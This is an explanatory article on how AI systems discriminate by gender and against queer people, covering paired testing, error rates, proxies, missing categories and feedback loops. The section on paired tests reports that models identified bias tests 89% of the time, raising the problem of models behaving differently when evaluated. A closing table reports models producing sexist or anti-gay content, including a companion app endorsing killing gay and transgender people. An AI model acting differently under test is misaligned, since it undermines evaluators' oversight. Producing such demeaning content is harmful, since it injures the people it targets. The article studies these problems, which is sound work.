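# Gender discrimination by AI systems: how biased data and design harm women and queer people

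## What it means for an AI system to discriminate by gender

An AI system discriminates by gender when it treats people worse because of their sex, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) gave Google's language model Gemma the social care case notes of older people in London, with each person described once as a man and once as a woman, and compared the summaries. From one set of notes, Gemma described the man as a 78-year-old with a "complex medical history" and the woman as a 78-year-old living alone in a town house.

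Care managers use such notes to judge how urgently someone needs help, so a difference in wording could lead to a difference in care. Rickman did not measure whether it does. Much of the argument over gender and AI concerns the same uncertainty about how a system's output affects people.

### How a model learns and what it is for

Programmers once wrote most decision rules by hand, but a machine-learning model learns its rules from patterns in training data, such as records, text or images. In the simplest arrangement, each training example has a label, which is the answer the model has to predict. A hiring tool might learn from ten thousand old applications labelled "hired" or "not hired". The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn each application into a prediction. The training procedure measures how far the prediction is from the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce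 the error, and repeats this many times. The employer then uses the finished model to assess new applicants.

Nothing in that procedure checks whether the old decisions were fair. The model predicts whom the employer used to hire, and it can use any feature that improves the prediction. That includes proxies, which are features that stand in for others, as a women's college on a résumé stands in for gender. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool favored words such as "executed" and "captured", which the American Bar Association describes as common in male engineers' résumés.

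Some systems score people by estimating, for example, how likely an applicant is to succeed or a borrower to default. Others classify them, for example by assigning a gender to a face. Generative systems produce text or images. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text, mostly by having them predict what comes next. Developers then shape how the model behaves in a later stage called post-training, often using human ratings of its answers. American women now encounter scoring and generative systems when they apply for work, borrow money or see a doctor, according to the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), and a free app can fabricate a sexual image of them in minutes.

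The categories overlap in practice, because a model built to write text can also be used to score people. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current language models rate job applicants from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four.

### Sex, gender and what a record should hold

Sex refers to physical features: chromosomes, gonads, hormones, genitalia and gametes. Gender refers to the social meanings and practices that people attach to those features. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) is the source of both definitions. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. Transgender people have a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and non-binary people do not identify as only a woman or only a man. Sexual orientation concerns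 the sex or gender of the people someone is attracted to. "Queer people" here means people who are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, non-binary or otherwise outside heterosexual and gender norms.

Experts disagree about whether a system should record sex or gender. In the United States, the National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) recommended collecting gender by default. The Sullivan Review, which the British government commissioned, chose nearly the opposite default. It said a question about sex should mean sex at birth, with "male" and "female" as the possible answers, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (2025). University of Glasgow researchers replied in February 2026 that the review's recommendations could damage research quality and threaten trans people's rights, according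 to the university's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations*.

Both camps agree that sex and gender should be kept distinct. The American panel warned against conflating gender with biological sex, and the Sullivan Review, in Personnel Today's summary, called sex and gender identity distinct concepts that need separate questions. The dispute has practical consequences when a form has only one box. A tool that estimates a drug dose may need a physical trait, while a tool that writes letters needs the recipient's preferred form of address. A single column of M and F doesn't reliably provide either, and nobody can use it to find out whether a model fails transgender or non-binary people more often.

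Sexual orientation raises a similar difficulty. Baker notes in *Measuring Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity* that the question the American panel recommended captures only identity, because it asks how respondents think of themselves. Where records have no field for sexual orientation, no one can calculate an error rate for gay or bisexual people.

Researchers who test AI systems mostly work with two categories, male and female. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), an audit of six language models, uses "sex" for the variable the researchers change and "gender" for the wider pattern of stereotypes. The paper acknowledges that a binary variable misses part of the spectrum of gender identity. This leaves a large gap in the evidence on queer people, even when the results for women are good.

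### Kinds of harm, kinds of discrimination

Allocative harm is the loss of a good, such as a job, a loan or a treatment. Representational harm is being stereotyped, demeaned, misnamed or made invisible, even if nothing tangible follows. The London summaries could involve both. Their vaguer language about women's illnesses is in itself a representational harm, and it also causes allocative harm if a manager gives a woman less care after reading her summary.

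Discrimination law in many countries distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as giving the same application a lower score under a woman's name. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. American lawyers call the unequal effect of such a rule "disparate impact", and a hiring algorithm can have this effect even if it doesn't use gender as an input.

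The hiring platform Gild is an example of indirect discrimination. *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* (Smith and Rustagi, 2021), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (SSIR), describes how Gild ranked programmers partly by their activity in online coding communities. Women have less time for these communities because they do more unpaid care, and some use male identities online to avoid harassment. Smith and Rustagi conclude that the tool systematically ranked women lower, though they give no figures for the gap. If they are right, the tool's legality would depend on how well online activity predicts good programming.

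### Measuring errors

Studies of scoring systems often use four measures. The table applies them to an invented tool that recommends job applicants for interview. It assumes we know which applicants would have done the job well, though this is hard to know in practice.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suited to the job | 32 | 50 |
| Recommended by the tool | 20 | 50 |
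| Recommended and suited | 16 | 40 |
| **Selection rate:** recommended, out of all applicants | 20% | 50% |
| **False negative rate:** suited but rejected, out of all suited | 16 of 32 = 50% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| **False positive rate:** unsuited but recommended, out of all unsuited | 4 of 68 = 6% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| **Calibration:** suited, out of those recommended | 16 of 20 = 80% | 40 of 50 = 80% |
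| **Calibration:** suited, out of those rejected | 16 of 80 = 20% | 10 of 50 = 20% |

A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. This tool is calibrated because a recommendation means an 80% chance of being suited for both women and men. Yet it rejects half of the suited women and only a fifth of the suited men. Its maker could call it equally accurate for both sexes, and a rejected woman could reply that a man of her ability had a much better chance. Both would be right, because an imperfect tool cannot equalise calibration and both error rates when the groups differ in their share of suited people.

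Which error does more harm depends on how the system is used. A false negative in a system that looks for disease is a missed illness, while a false positive in one that looks for benefit fraud puts an honest claimant under suspicion. In hiring, the false negative rate is often the hardest figure to obtain, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

### What a paired test can and cannot show

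A paired test gets round the missing truth. Researchers take one case, change only the gender signal, and compare the outputs. The method predates AI: *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers matched fictitious applications under distinctively White or Black names and compared the callbacks. The corresponding definition for machine learning comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. For gender, and for every possible output y:

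P(output = y for this person, with gender set to female) = P(output = y for this person, with gender set to male)

Rickman's study shows how much care the method takes. He started with 2,030 written portraits of people's needs and removed duplicates, overlong texts and any portrait that would stop making sense with the pronouns changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy. After further checks, 617 pairs of male and female versions remained. Both versions used the same terms equally often, so any imbalance in the summaries had to come from the summarising model. Gemma wrote "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. Given the same notes, Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in any word, theme or measure of tone. These were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems, but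 it shows that two models of the same generation can behave quite differently.

Rickman also had to filter out texts that mentioned domestic violence. A paired test can use only cases that still make sense when the gender is swapped, so it excludes many of the situations where being a woman matters most.

Random sensitivity to wording is another problem. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They propose that researchers compare every gender swap with a rewording of similar size. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method still found a clear gender bias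 when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Measured bias also depends on how a study signals the user's gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race or gender through a name, an explicit statement, earlier conversation or, for race, dialect. The size of the gap between groups, and sometimes its direction, changed with the signal. Their main results concern race, but they report similar patterns for gender. A study that relies on first names alone may therefore miss how a model responds to a user who has mentioned being a woman.

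Models can also recognize when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names, then asked what the request had been for. The models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting. They ranked the identical candidates equally in every case, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, though they do make the undisguised test uninformative. In disguised versions, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference the study measured.

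Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to treating sex as a cause that can be separated from its effects. Their example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. A standard causal analysis separates a "direct" effect of sex on admission from an "indirect" effect through choice of department, and measures the direct effect by holding the department fixed. This works only if an analyst can change a person's sex while everything else keeps its meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that much of what sex supposedly causes, such as who enters which field, is part of what being a woman or a man means in a society.

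The objection does not weaken the evidence against Gemma, whose summaries changed when only the gender did. It matters when a paired test finds no difference, because such tests are good at detecting direct discrimination but mostly miss indirect discrimination. If Gild's tool gave "Mary" and "Mark" the same score for identical coding histories, it would pass a paired test, but women with less time to spend online would still rank lower.

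They also don't measure how often real people are harmed. Estimating this for the London summaries would require knowing how many councils use the model, how much staff rely on its text, and how many decisions change as a result. Rickman expects face-to-face assessment to weaken first impressions but doubts it would eliminate them.

### Do 44% of AI systems show gender bias?

One widely repeated statistic appears to give an overall rate of gender bias in AI. In a study of 133 AI systems, 44% showed gender bias and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* (June 2026) opens with the study, and UN News' *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* cited the figure as evidence that the problem is widespread. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into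 AI* (2026) repeated it and named the source as the Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership at the Haas business school in Berkeley. A UN Women explainer had described the study in much the same terms in June 2024.

The original source is Smith and Rustagi's 2021 SSIR article, which refers to "around 133 biased systems". Later versions omit the word "biased". Smith and Rustagi's centre tracked publicly available instances of bias going back to 1988 and sorted them by type. Of these, 59 involved gender, and 34 of those also involved race. The count probably comes from the public list kept by the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership, *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, although the list's description does not give the number 133. The entries are described as examples of "documented bias", and readers can submit more. Two of the entries are image datasets, not AI systems.

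The list includes only systems in which someone had already reported bias, so the 44% is the share of known bias cases that involve gender. It is not even a rough estimate of the rate among all AI systems, which could be lower because the list leaves out systems without bias, or higher because many biased systems are never reported. The count also stops in 2021, before the language models that UN Women's article is mainly about.

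The article's figures are also inconsistent. Smith and Rustagi give 59 out of 133 as 44.2%, but it is 44.4%. Their breakdown of harms is presented as covering the 59 gender cases, but the percentages don't fit a base of 59. All six match whole numbers out of 117, which suggests that the breakdown came from a different version of the list. These discrepancies matter far less than how the cases got onto the list.

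Measuring what share of AI systems discriminate by gender would require a register of systems in use, a random sample from it, and the same test with the same threshold for each system. Reviews of published research do not provide this measurement. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. That is a share of studies, not of systems. Several of the studies tested versions of the same few models, and researchers may well choose to test where they expect to find bias.

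## How records and design choices put gender bias into a model

Gender bias can enter a model at any stage of its development, and the right fix depends on the stage. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this with two engineers in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's because it was trained on too few examples of women. She adds photographs of women, and it improves. Her colleague builds a tool that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on the ratings people gave to earlier candidates. It also marks women down, but adding more rated women doesn't help. The tool already had enough examples of women, but it was learning to imitate raters who scored women lower, and the new ratings have the same bias.

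### Past decisions used as labels

Managers' past decisions are the easiest labels to obtain for training a hiring tool. A model trained on them scores new applicants by how closely they resemble the people those managers favoured.

Take an invented employer with 1,000 old applications, 500 from women and 500 from men. Half of each group can do the job, and a skills test identifies exactly who they are. Past managers hired nobody who failed the test. Among those who passed, they hired 200 of the 250 men but only 100 of the 250 women. A model with access to the test result and the applicant's gender learns these rates:

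P(hired, for a man who passed) = 200 / 250 = 0.8

P(hired, for a woman who passed) = 100 / 250 = 0.4

If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, every able man gets an interview and no able woman does. This cut-off makes the managers' bias worse, because they did hire some able women, though half as often as able men. Collecting ten times as many applications judged by the same managers would give the same two hiring rates.

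Ordinary testing would not reveal the fault, because developers usually check how often the model's predictions match old records held back from training. This model matches 85% of the managers' decisions. A fair model that recommended everyone who passed the test would score lower, at 80%, mostly because the managers turned down so many able women.

### Too few examples of a group

Training usually reduces the average error, and a small group contributes little to an average. Suppose a dating site trains software to spot fake profiles on 1,000 real and fake examples, of which 475 present a woman, 475 a man and 50 a non-binary person. A first name and photo that suggest different genders are a useful sign of a fake profile for most users, but mean very little for non-binary users. Software that relies on this sign could misjudge many non-binary users and still have a low average error.

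| | Errors on 950 women's and men's profiles | Errors on 50 non-binary people's profiles | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, which uses the mismatch | 38 (4%) | 24 (48%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Version B, which ignores it | 76 (8%) | 4 (8%) | 80 (8.0%) |

The quantity that training reduces is:

average error = 0.95 × (error on the large group) + 0.05 × (error on the small group)

A one-point improvement for the large group therefore counts as much as a 19-point improvement for the small one. Training favours version A, which is right about 94% of the time overall but only slightly more than half the time for non-binary users.

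More data helps if the site has been undersampling non-binary people. But if they really are 5% of its users, a larger random sample will contain the same 5% and favour the same version. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a representative sample leaves a model less certain about a group that makes up 5% of the population, because it contains fewer examples of that group. The group's error rate is also harder to measure. With 50 profiles, the 48% error rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about one point for the other 950.

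Suresh and Guttag use "aggregation bias" to mean fitting one rule to groups for whom the same feature means different things. The dating site could avoid it by applying version A to most users and version B to non-binary users, but only if its records show who is non-binary.

### A target that measures the wrong thing

Developers have to choose something measurable to predict, and the records often don't contain what they care about. Factory managers may want to know who works carefully but have only supervisors' reports of mistakes, and university staff who want to know which students will succeed may have only grades. The model learns to predict the stand-in, but developers often label its output with the name of the real thing, such as "performance" or "potential".

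The substitution does harm when the stand-in tracks the real quantity differently for women and men. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers whom supervisors watch more closely than others. To use invented numbers, suppose women and men each make 10 mistakes per 1,000 parts, but supervisors inspect 80% of the women's parts and 40% of the men's. The records will show 8 mistakes for women and 4 for men, and a model trained on them will rate women as twice as error-prone. If managers respond by inspecting all the women's parts, the next records will show 10 mistakes for women. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors miss an illness more often in women, because diagnoses then understate how many women are ill relative to men.

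More records of the same kind would not help here. The Gender Equity Policy Institute likewise distinguishes systems that need more representative data from those that need a different prediction target.

The people who label the data also need the target explained to them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns against treating these workers as the root of the problem. It cites research on "instruction bias", which enters through the instructions written by whoever commissioned the labels.

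### Proxies

Deleting the gender field from the invented employer's model removes the gap. With only the test result left, the model gives every able applicant the same score, 300 / 500 = 0.6, so all of them get interviews.

Real applications contain much more than a test result. Suppose the form also records career breaks, and that 200 of the 250 able women and 50 of the 250 able men have taken one. Suppose too that breaks make no difference to performance and that the managers ignored them. The model still finds them useful, because they help it predict whom the managers hired:

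With a break: (200 women × 0.4 + 50 men × 0.8) / 250 = 120 / 250 = 0.48

Without a break: (50 women × 0.4 + 200 men × 0.8) / 250 = 180 / 250 = 0.72

Applicants with a break now fall below the cut-off of 0.5.

| Who or what decides | Able women chosen | Able men chosen | Match with the managers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | 100 of 250 (40%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | |
| Model with test result and gender | 0 of 250 (0%) | 250 of 250 (100%) | 85% |
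| Model with test result only | 250 of 250 (100%) | 250 of 250 (100%) | 80% |
| Model with test result and career break | 50 of 250 (20%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 81% |

The proxy restores the gap and makes it wider than the managers' own. It also denies 50 able men an interview because they share a feature that is more common among women. A paired test that swapped only the name on the application would not detect the problem. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a review of the field, calls leaving out protected traits "fairness through unawareness" and judges it generally insufficient for this reason.

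Deleting names and personal details from a résumé can leave traces of gender in the wording. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles with no gender information, pairing each profile with 40 names, half of them women's. They then deleted the names and personal details from the résumés and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies still correctly identified whether a résumé had been written for a man's or a woman's name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing.

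The strongest clue to an applicant's gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. GPT-4o-mini's résumés for men more often contained the gendered equivalents *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, and the cleaning step hid the gendered ending but left the choice of word visible. The applicants' profiles contained no such clue; the models added it when they wrote the résumés. These are small, older models, and Leininger and colleagues stress that recoverable gender is a precondition for bias, not evidence of discriminatory hiring.

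Hobbies, languages and activities can also reveal who an applicant is after anonymisation, according to *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026). Deleting them all would remove some information relevant to the job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, may hint at an applicant's gender, but it may also show technical interest.

### Missing categories

Suppose the dating site's database offers only "male" and "female", and its 50 non-binary users are split evenly between the two. An auditor checks version A for gender bias. Among the 500 people filed as female, the software makes 31 errors, 19 on women and 12 on non-binary people. The figures are the same for the 500 people filed as male. The auditor reports an error rate of 6.2% for both groups and finds no disparity. The auditor cannot recover the 48% error rate for non-binary users from this database, because it doesn't record which users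 are non-binary.

The problem is more fundamental in software that classifies people by gender, because its training examples have only two possible labels and the model learns to assign one of them to everyone. Either label is wrong for a non-binary person, but the result counts as correct whenever it matches the database entry that the person had to choose.

People's data can end up sorted into two genders even after a site stops asking for their gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines gender bias in recruiting on the job site Jobindex, which recorded gender as "Not provided" for everyone who registered a CV after September 2021. To compare women and men, the researchers had to infer gender from first names. They used about 600,000 names with self-reported genders and assigned "Male" or "Female" according to which was more common for each name. The method leaves some people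 unclassified, such as those whose names aren't on the list, but it can't identify anyone as non-binary.

Sexual orientation is usually missing from records altogether. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes sexual orientation and gender identity as often missing, unknown or impossible to measure. People have good reasons to withhold them, because being outed can lead to job loss or violence. Some countries criminalise homosexuality, and authorities there already use dating apps to find and entrap queer people. A model can still respond to related clues, such as voluntary work for a gay charity on a résumé, and without the missing data the employer cannot check whether it does.

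The standard advice to collect more data therefore creates a dilemma. *Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of an organisation of queer AI researchers, warns that collecting data about queer people often happens without their consent and exposes them to serious privacy risks and even violence. Using software to guess whether someone is queer is also dangerous, because the guess can out them.

### Outputs that become training data

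Finally, a released model can pass gender bias to later models through the text it produces. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, a share that had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Developers take much of their training text from pages that crawlers can reach, so the next models will learn partly from the output of today's. If AI text links nurses with women a little more strongly than human writing does, the next model may learn the stronger link and then exaggerate it further.

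The Gender Equity Policy Institute lists this loop among four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people. Experiments show that the loop can occur, but their results vary. In an early example from image recognition, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) showed that image categories with mostly men became more male, and those with mostly women became more female.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, reproduced the loop with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they tested how well the model could identify real people's professions from their biographies and calculated an index of how much its success differed between women and men.

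The result depended on how the model wrote the new biographies. When it continued the opening words of real ones, the index rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote complete biographies after three examples, the index reached 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model was breaking down, and its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before such a breakdown becomes obvious. Their first round supports this, because the index for the continued biographies rose to 15.8 while the knowledge score hardly changed.

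For *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues mixed real biographies with text that Llama 3.1 8B had generated, in proportions from 5% to 50%, and retrained the model on the mixture. It became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but men's rose more in most versions of the model. Most of the added text came from prompts that deliberately introduced a bias, so the experiment shows how readily a model absorbs biased text, not how much bias ordinary AI text contains.

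Bias can also shrink, at least on some measures, when a model's output is fed back to it. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B sets of instructions with different levels of gender stereotyping, had it write new ones, and fed those back for three generations without retraining the model. On a measure of how far the meaning of each text leaned towards one gender, bias rose by 36% from a low start and fell by 26% from a high one. They interpret this as a pull towards the model's own level of bias, although the two scores had not converged after three generations. A count of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs rose by 71% from the low start and barely changed from the high one.

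These experiments used small models and a few rounds. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or careful filtering of the generated text could produce different results. It is unknown whether the loop is widening gender gaps in the leading commercial models.

### Is the data the problem?

In June 2020, AI software that sharpened blurred portraits drew criticism for making people look white. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The reply started a public argument with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) uses the dispute to argue that algorithms are also part of the problem. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) similarly distinguishes data-driven bias, which comes from the records, from design-driven bias, which comes from developers' choices of features, objectives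 and measures of success.

One way to test LeCun's claim is to ask which failures would remain if every group appeared in the data in its true proportion. The smile detector would improve, but the invented employer's model would not, because even if its 1,000 applications were a perfect sample, the labels would still record the managers' preferences. The factory's records would still depend on whom the supervisors watched. The dating site could include every user in its data and still file non-binary people as male or female, and training would still favour version A.

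Bad labels and missing categories are partly faults in the data, but they also result from design choices, which the term "biased data" hides. People chose to use hiring decisions as labels and to give the form only two boxes. If the employer's labels had recorded who could do the job, the test result would predict them perfectly and career breaks would add nothing to the prediction.

Accurate records can also produce results that people don't want. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that figure. Better measurement can't settle that question. Google changed its results to show more women.

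Several experiments have tried to separate the effects of data from those of design. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) found that image models exaggerated the gender skew in their training data, especially where the skew was already large. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) then balanced a collection of photographs so that each activity involved as many men as women. A second program, given only the activity labels, guessed the person's gender correctly 54% of the time, close to chance. Given the trained model's scores for the activities instead, it was correct 75% of the time, only slightly below the 77% before balancing. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled details in the photographs are the cause. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear more often with women in general, a model may treat children as a sign of cooking and so predict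 cooking too often for women. Such details are still part of the data, so the experiment is evidence against balancing labels as a remedy more than against LeCun's claim.

The way a model learns also affects how biased it becomes. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that models exaggerated a skew mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the thing they had to identify. The strength of the effect varied with the model's capacity, its overconfidence and the amount of training data. Speech translation software often has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that models did not simply choose the gender that was more common for that word in their training data.

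The clearest evidence for a design effect comes from changing only the settings of a trained model. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the operator chooses how many steps to use. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer. Depending on the number of steps, the share showing men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share showing women ranged from about one in 20 to one in 77. The skew was large at every setting, so the number of steps can't explain most of it.

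Developers make further choices in post-training, where they often use a reward model to score possible answers and steer a language model towards those that score well. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested five leading reward models on 240 pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of a word. One preferred the male version in 73% of pairs and another the female version in 65%, although the models' training data partly overlapped. They conclude that the direction of the preference depends largely on the individual training run. It also depends on the test, since changing the instructions reduced the 73% to 61%. The models agreed much more on a different set of sentences, where 12 of 16 reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the reverse. The study did not measure how much of this would carry over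 to a language model.

Nobody can yet say how much of a model's gender skew comes from each source. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study the training process itself, gives the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they actually work in it. Researchers have not measured how the share of women in the training images affects the share in the generated images across all the stages of training, so the developer would have to find the right mix by trial and error.

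## Stereotypes and stigma in what models write, draw and remove

A chatbot that describes gay people with contempt does representational harm, and a filter can do similar harm by deleting what queer people write. Researchers have measured some of these outputs carefully, but other widely quoted claims are based on a single answer from a model. Researchers know much less about how the outputs affect the people who see them.

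### How word use becomes a number

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software calculates it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined embeddings built from Google News articles. Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". The same arithmetic paired "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker".

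Counting how often words occur together would have missed some of these stereotypes. People often leave common assumptions unsaid, so the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and a simple count would make nursing look like a male job. The embedding reflects all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and it places the word closer to "female".

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, turned such observations into a test, which the journal Science published in 2017. The test gives each word w a score based on two sets of words, A and B:

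score(w) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B

The similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In this example, which uses invented similarities, A contains "office" and "salary", and B contains "home" and "children".

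| Name | Mean similarity to A (career) | Mean similarity to B (family) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.18 | +0.12 |
| Paul | 0.26 | 0.22 | +0.04 |
| Amy | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The men's names average +0.08 and the women's −0.08, a gap of 0.16. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.089, gives an effect size of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

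Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 in an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text, using eight names for each gender and eight words in each set. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of names separate, not how far apart they are. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would not change. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

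Some of the associations accurately reflected employment patterns. Across 50 occupations, the more strongly an occupation's name was associated with women, the larger women's share of its American workforce tended to be (a correlation of 0.90). A system that uses these associations could still treat a female engineer unfairly. Narayanan argued against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" such biases, according to Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*. He wanted developers to treat them as part of the language and decide explicitly which ones are acceptable.

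### Younger women and older men

US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and working men. But Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women consistently appeared younger than men online. They examined about 1.4 million pictures and videos from five sites: YouTube, Flickr, IMDb, Wikipedia and Google.

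Guilbeault and colleagues built their largest set of images by searching Google for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had three people judge the gender and age group of each face. They also used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates to rule out misjudged ages. Among the celebrities, the women were younger than the men by 6.5 years on IMDb, 5.4 years in Google Images and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. The researchers acknowledge that these gaps probably reflect whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes.

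Census figures that combine age, gender and occupation are unavailable, so the researchers matched 867 occupational categories to five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's images showed men as older. The same was true of production and services. This comparison shows that the images distort reality, but it is too coarse to show by how much for a particular job. The age gap also tended to be wider in occupations with higher status and pay, though these correlations were only about 0.1.

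Nine language models, including early embeddings and GPT-4, had the same association between men and older age. For GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, the researchers scored each of the 3,495 categories on how male and how old its associations were, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.87.

In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most requests included one of 32 names, half of them women's, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age that people associate with them. In the résumés, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 years less experience. Since only the name changed between requests, this is good evidence that the model treated the names differently.

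ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. Older men scored highest, but young women outscored young men. The differences were small. With occupation and name held constant, each additional year of age added about 0.04 points, so a 30-year difference added about 1.2 points. A further analysis found that the gain per year was about 0.04 points larger for men than for women. The résumés differed in content, so this stage was not a paired test, and an older applicant's résumé could score higher because it listed more experience. Audits of hiring decisions test for bias more directly.

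### Tests and single examples

In June 2026, UN Women wrote that about 20% of language models' responses were sexist or misogynistic when the models completed sentences that began with a person's gender. Some responses portrayed women as sex objects or as their husbands' property. The article doesn't name the models or date the test. The figure appears to come from a 2024 study by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which tested models that are now several generations old.

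*Build for Everyone*, a June 2026 report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, also cites the UNESCO study. The report draws on academic research, journalism such as a 2024 Wired investigation, and GLAAD's own monitoring. Its evidence about what models write and draw varies in strength.

| What GLAAD reports | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people about 70% of the time, and GPT-2 about 60% | UNESCO's 2024 test | Whether current models do the same |
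| Several models, including OpenAI's video generator Sora, tended to show queer people as young, white and purple-haired | Wired's 2024 investigation | How often this happened, and whether it still does |
| The companion app Replika endorsed killing gay and transgender people | One message, quoted from a study of companion chatbots | How often users see such messages |
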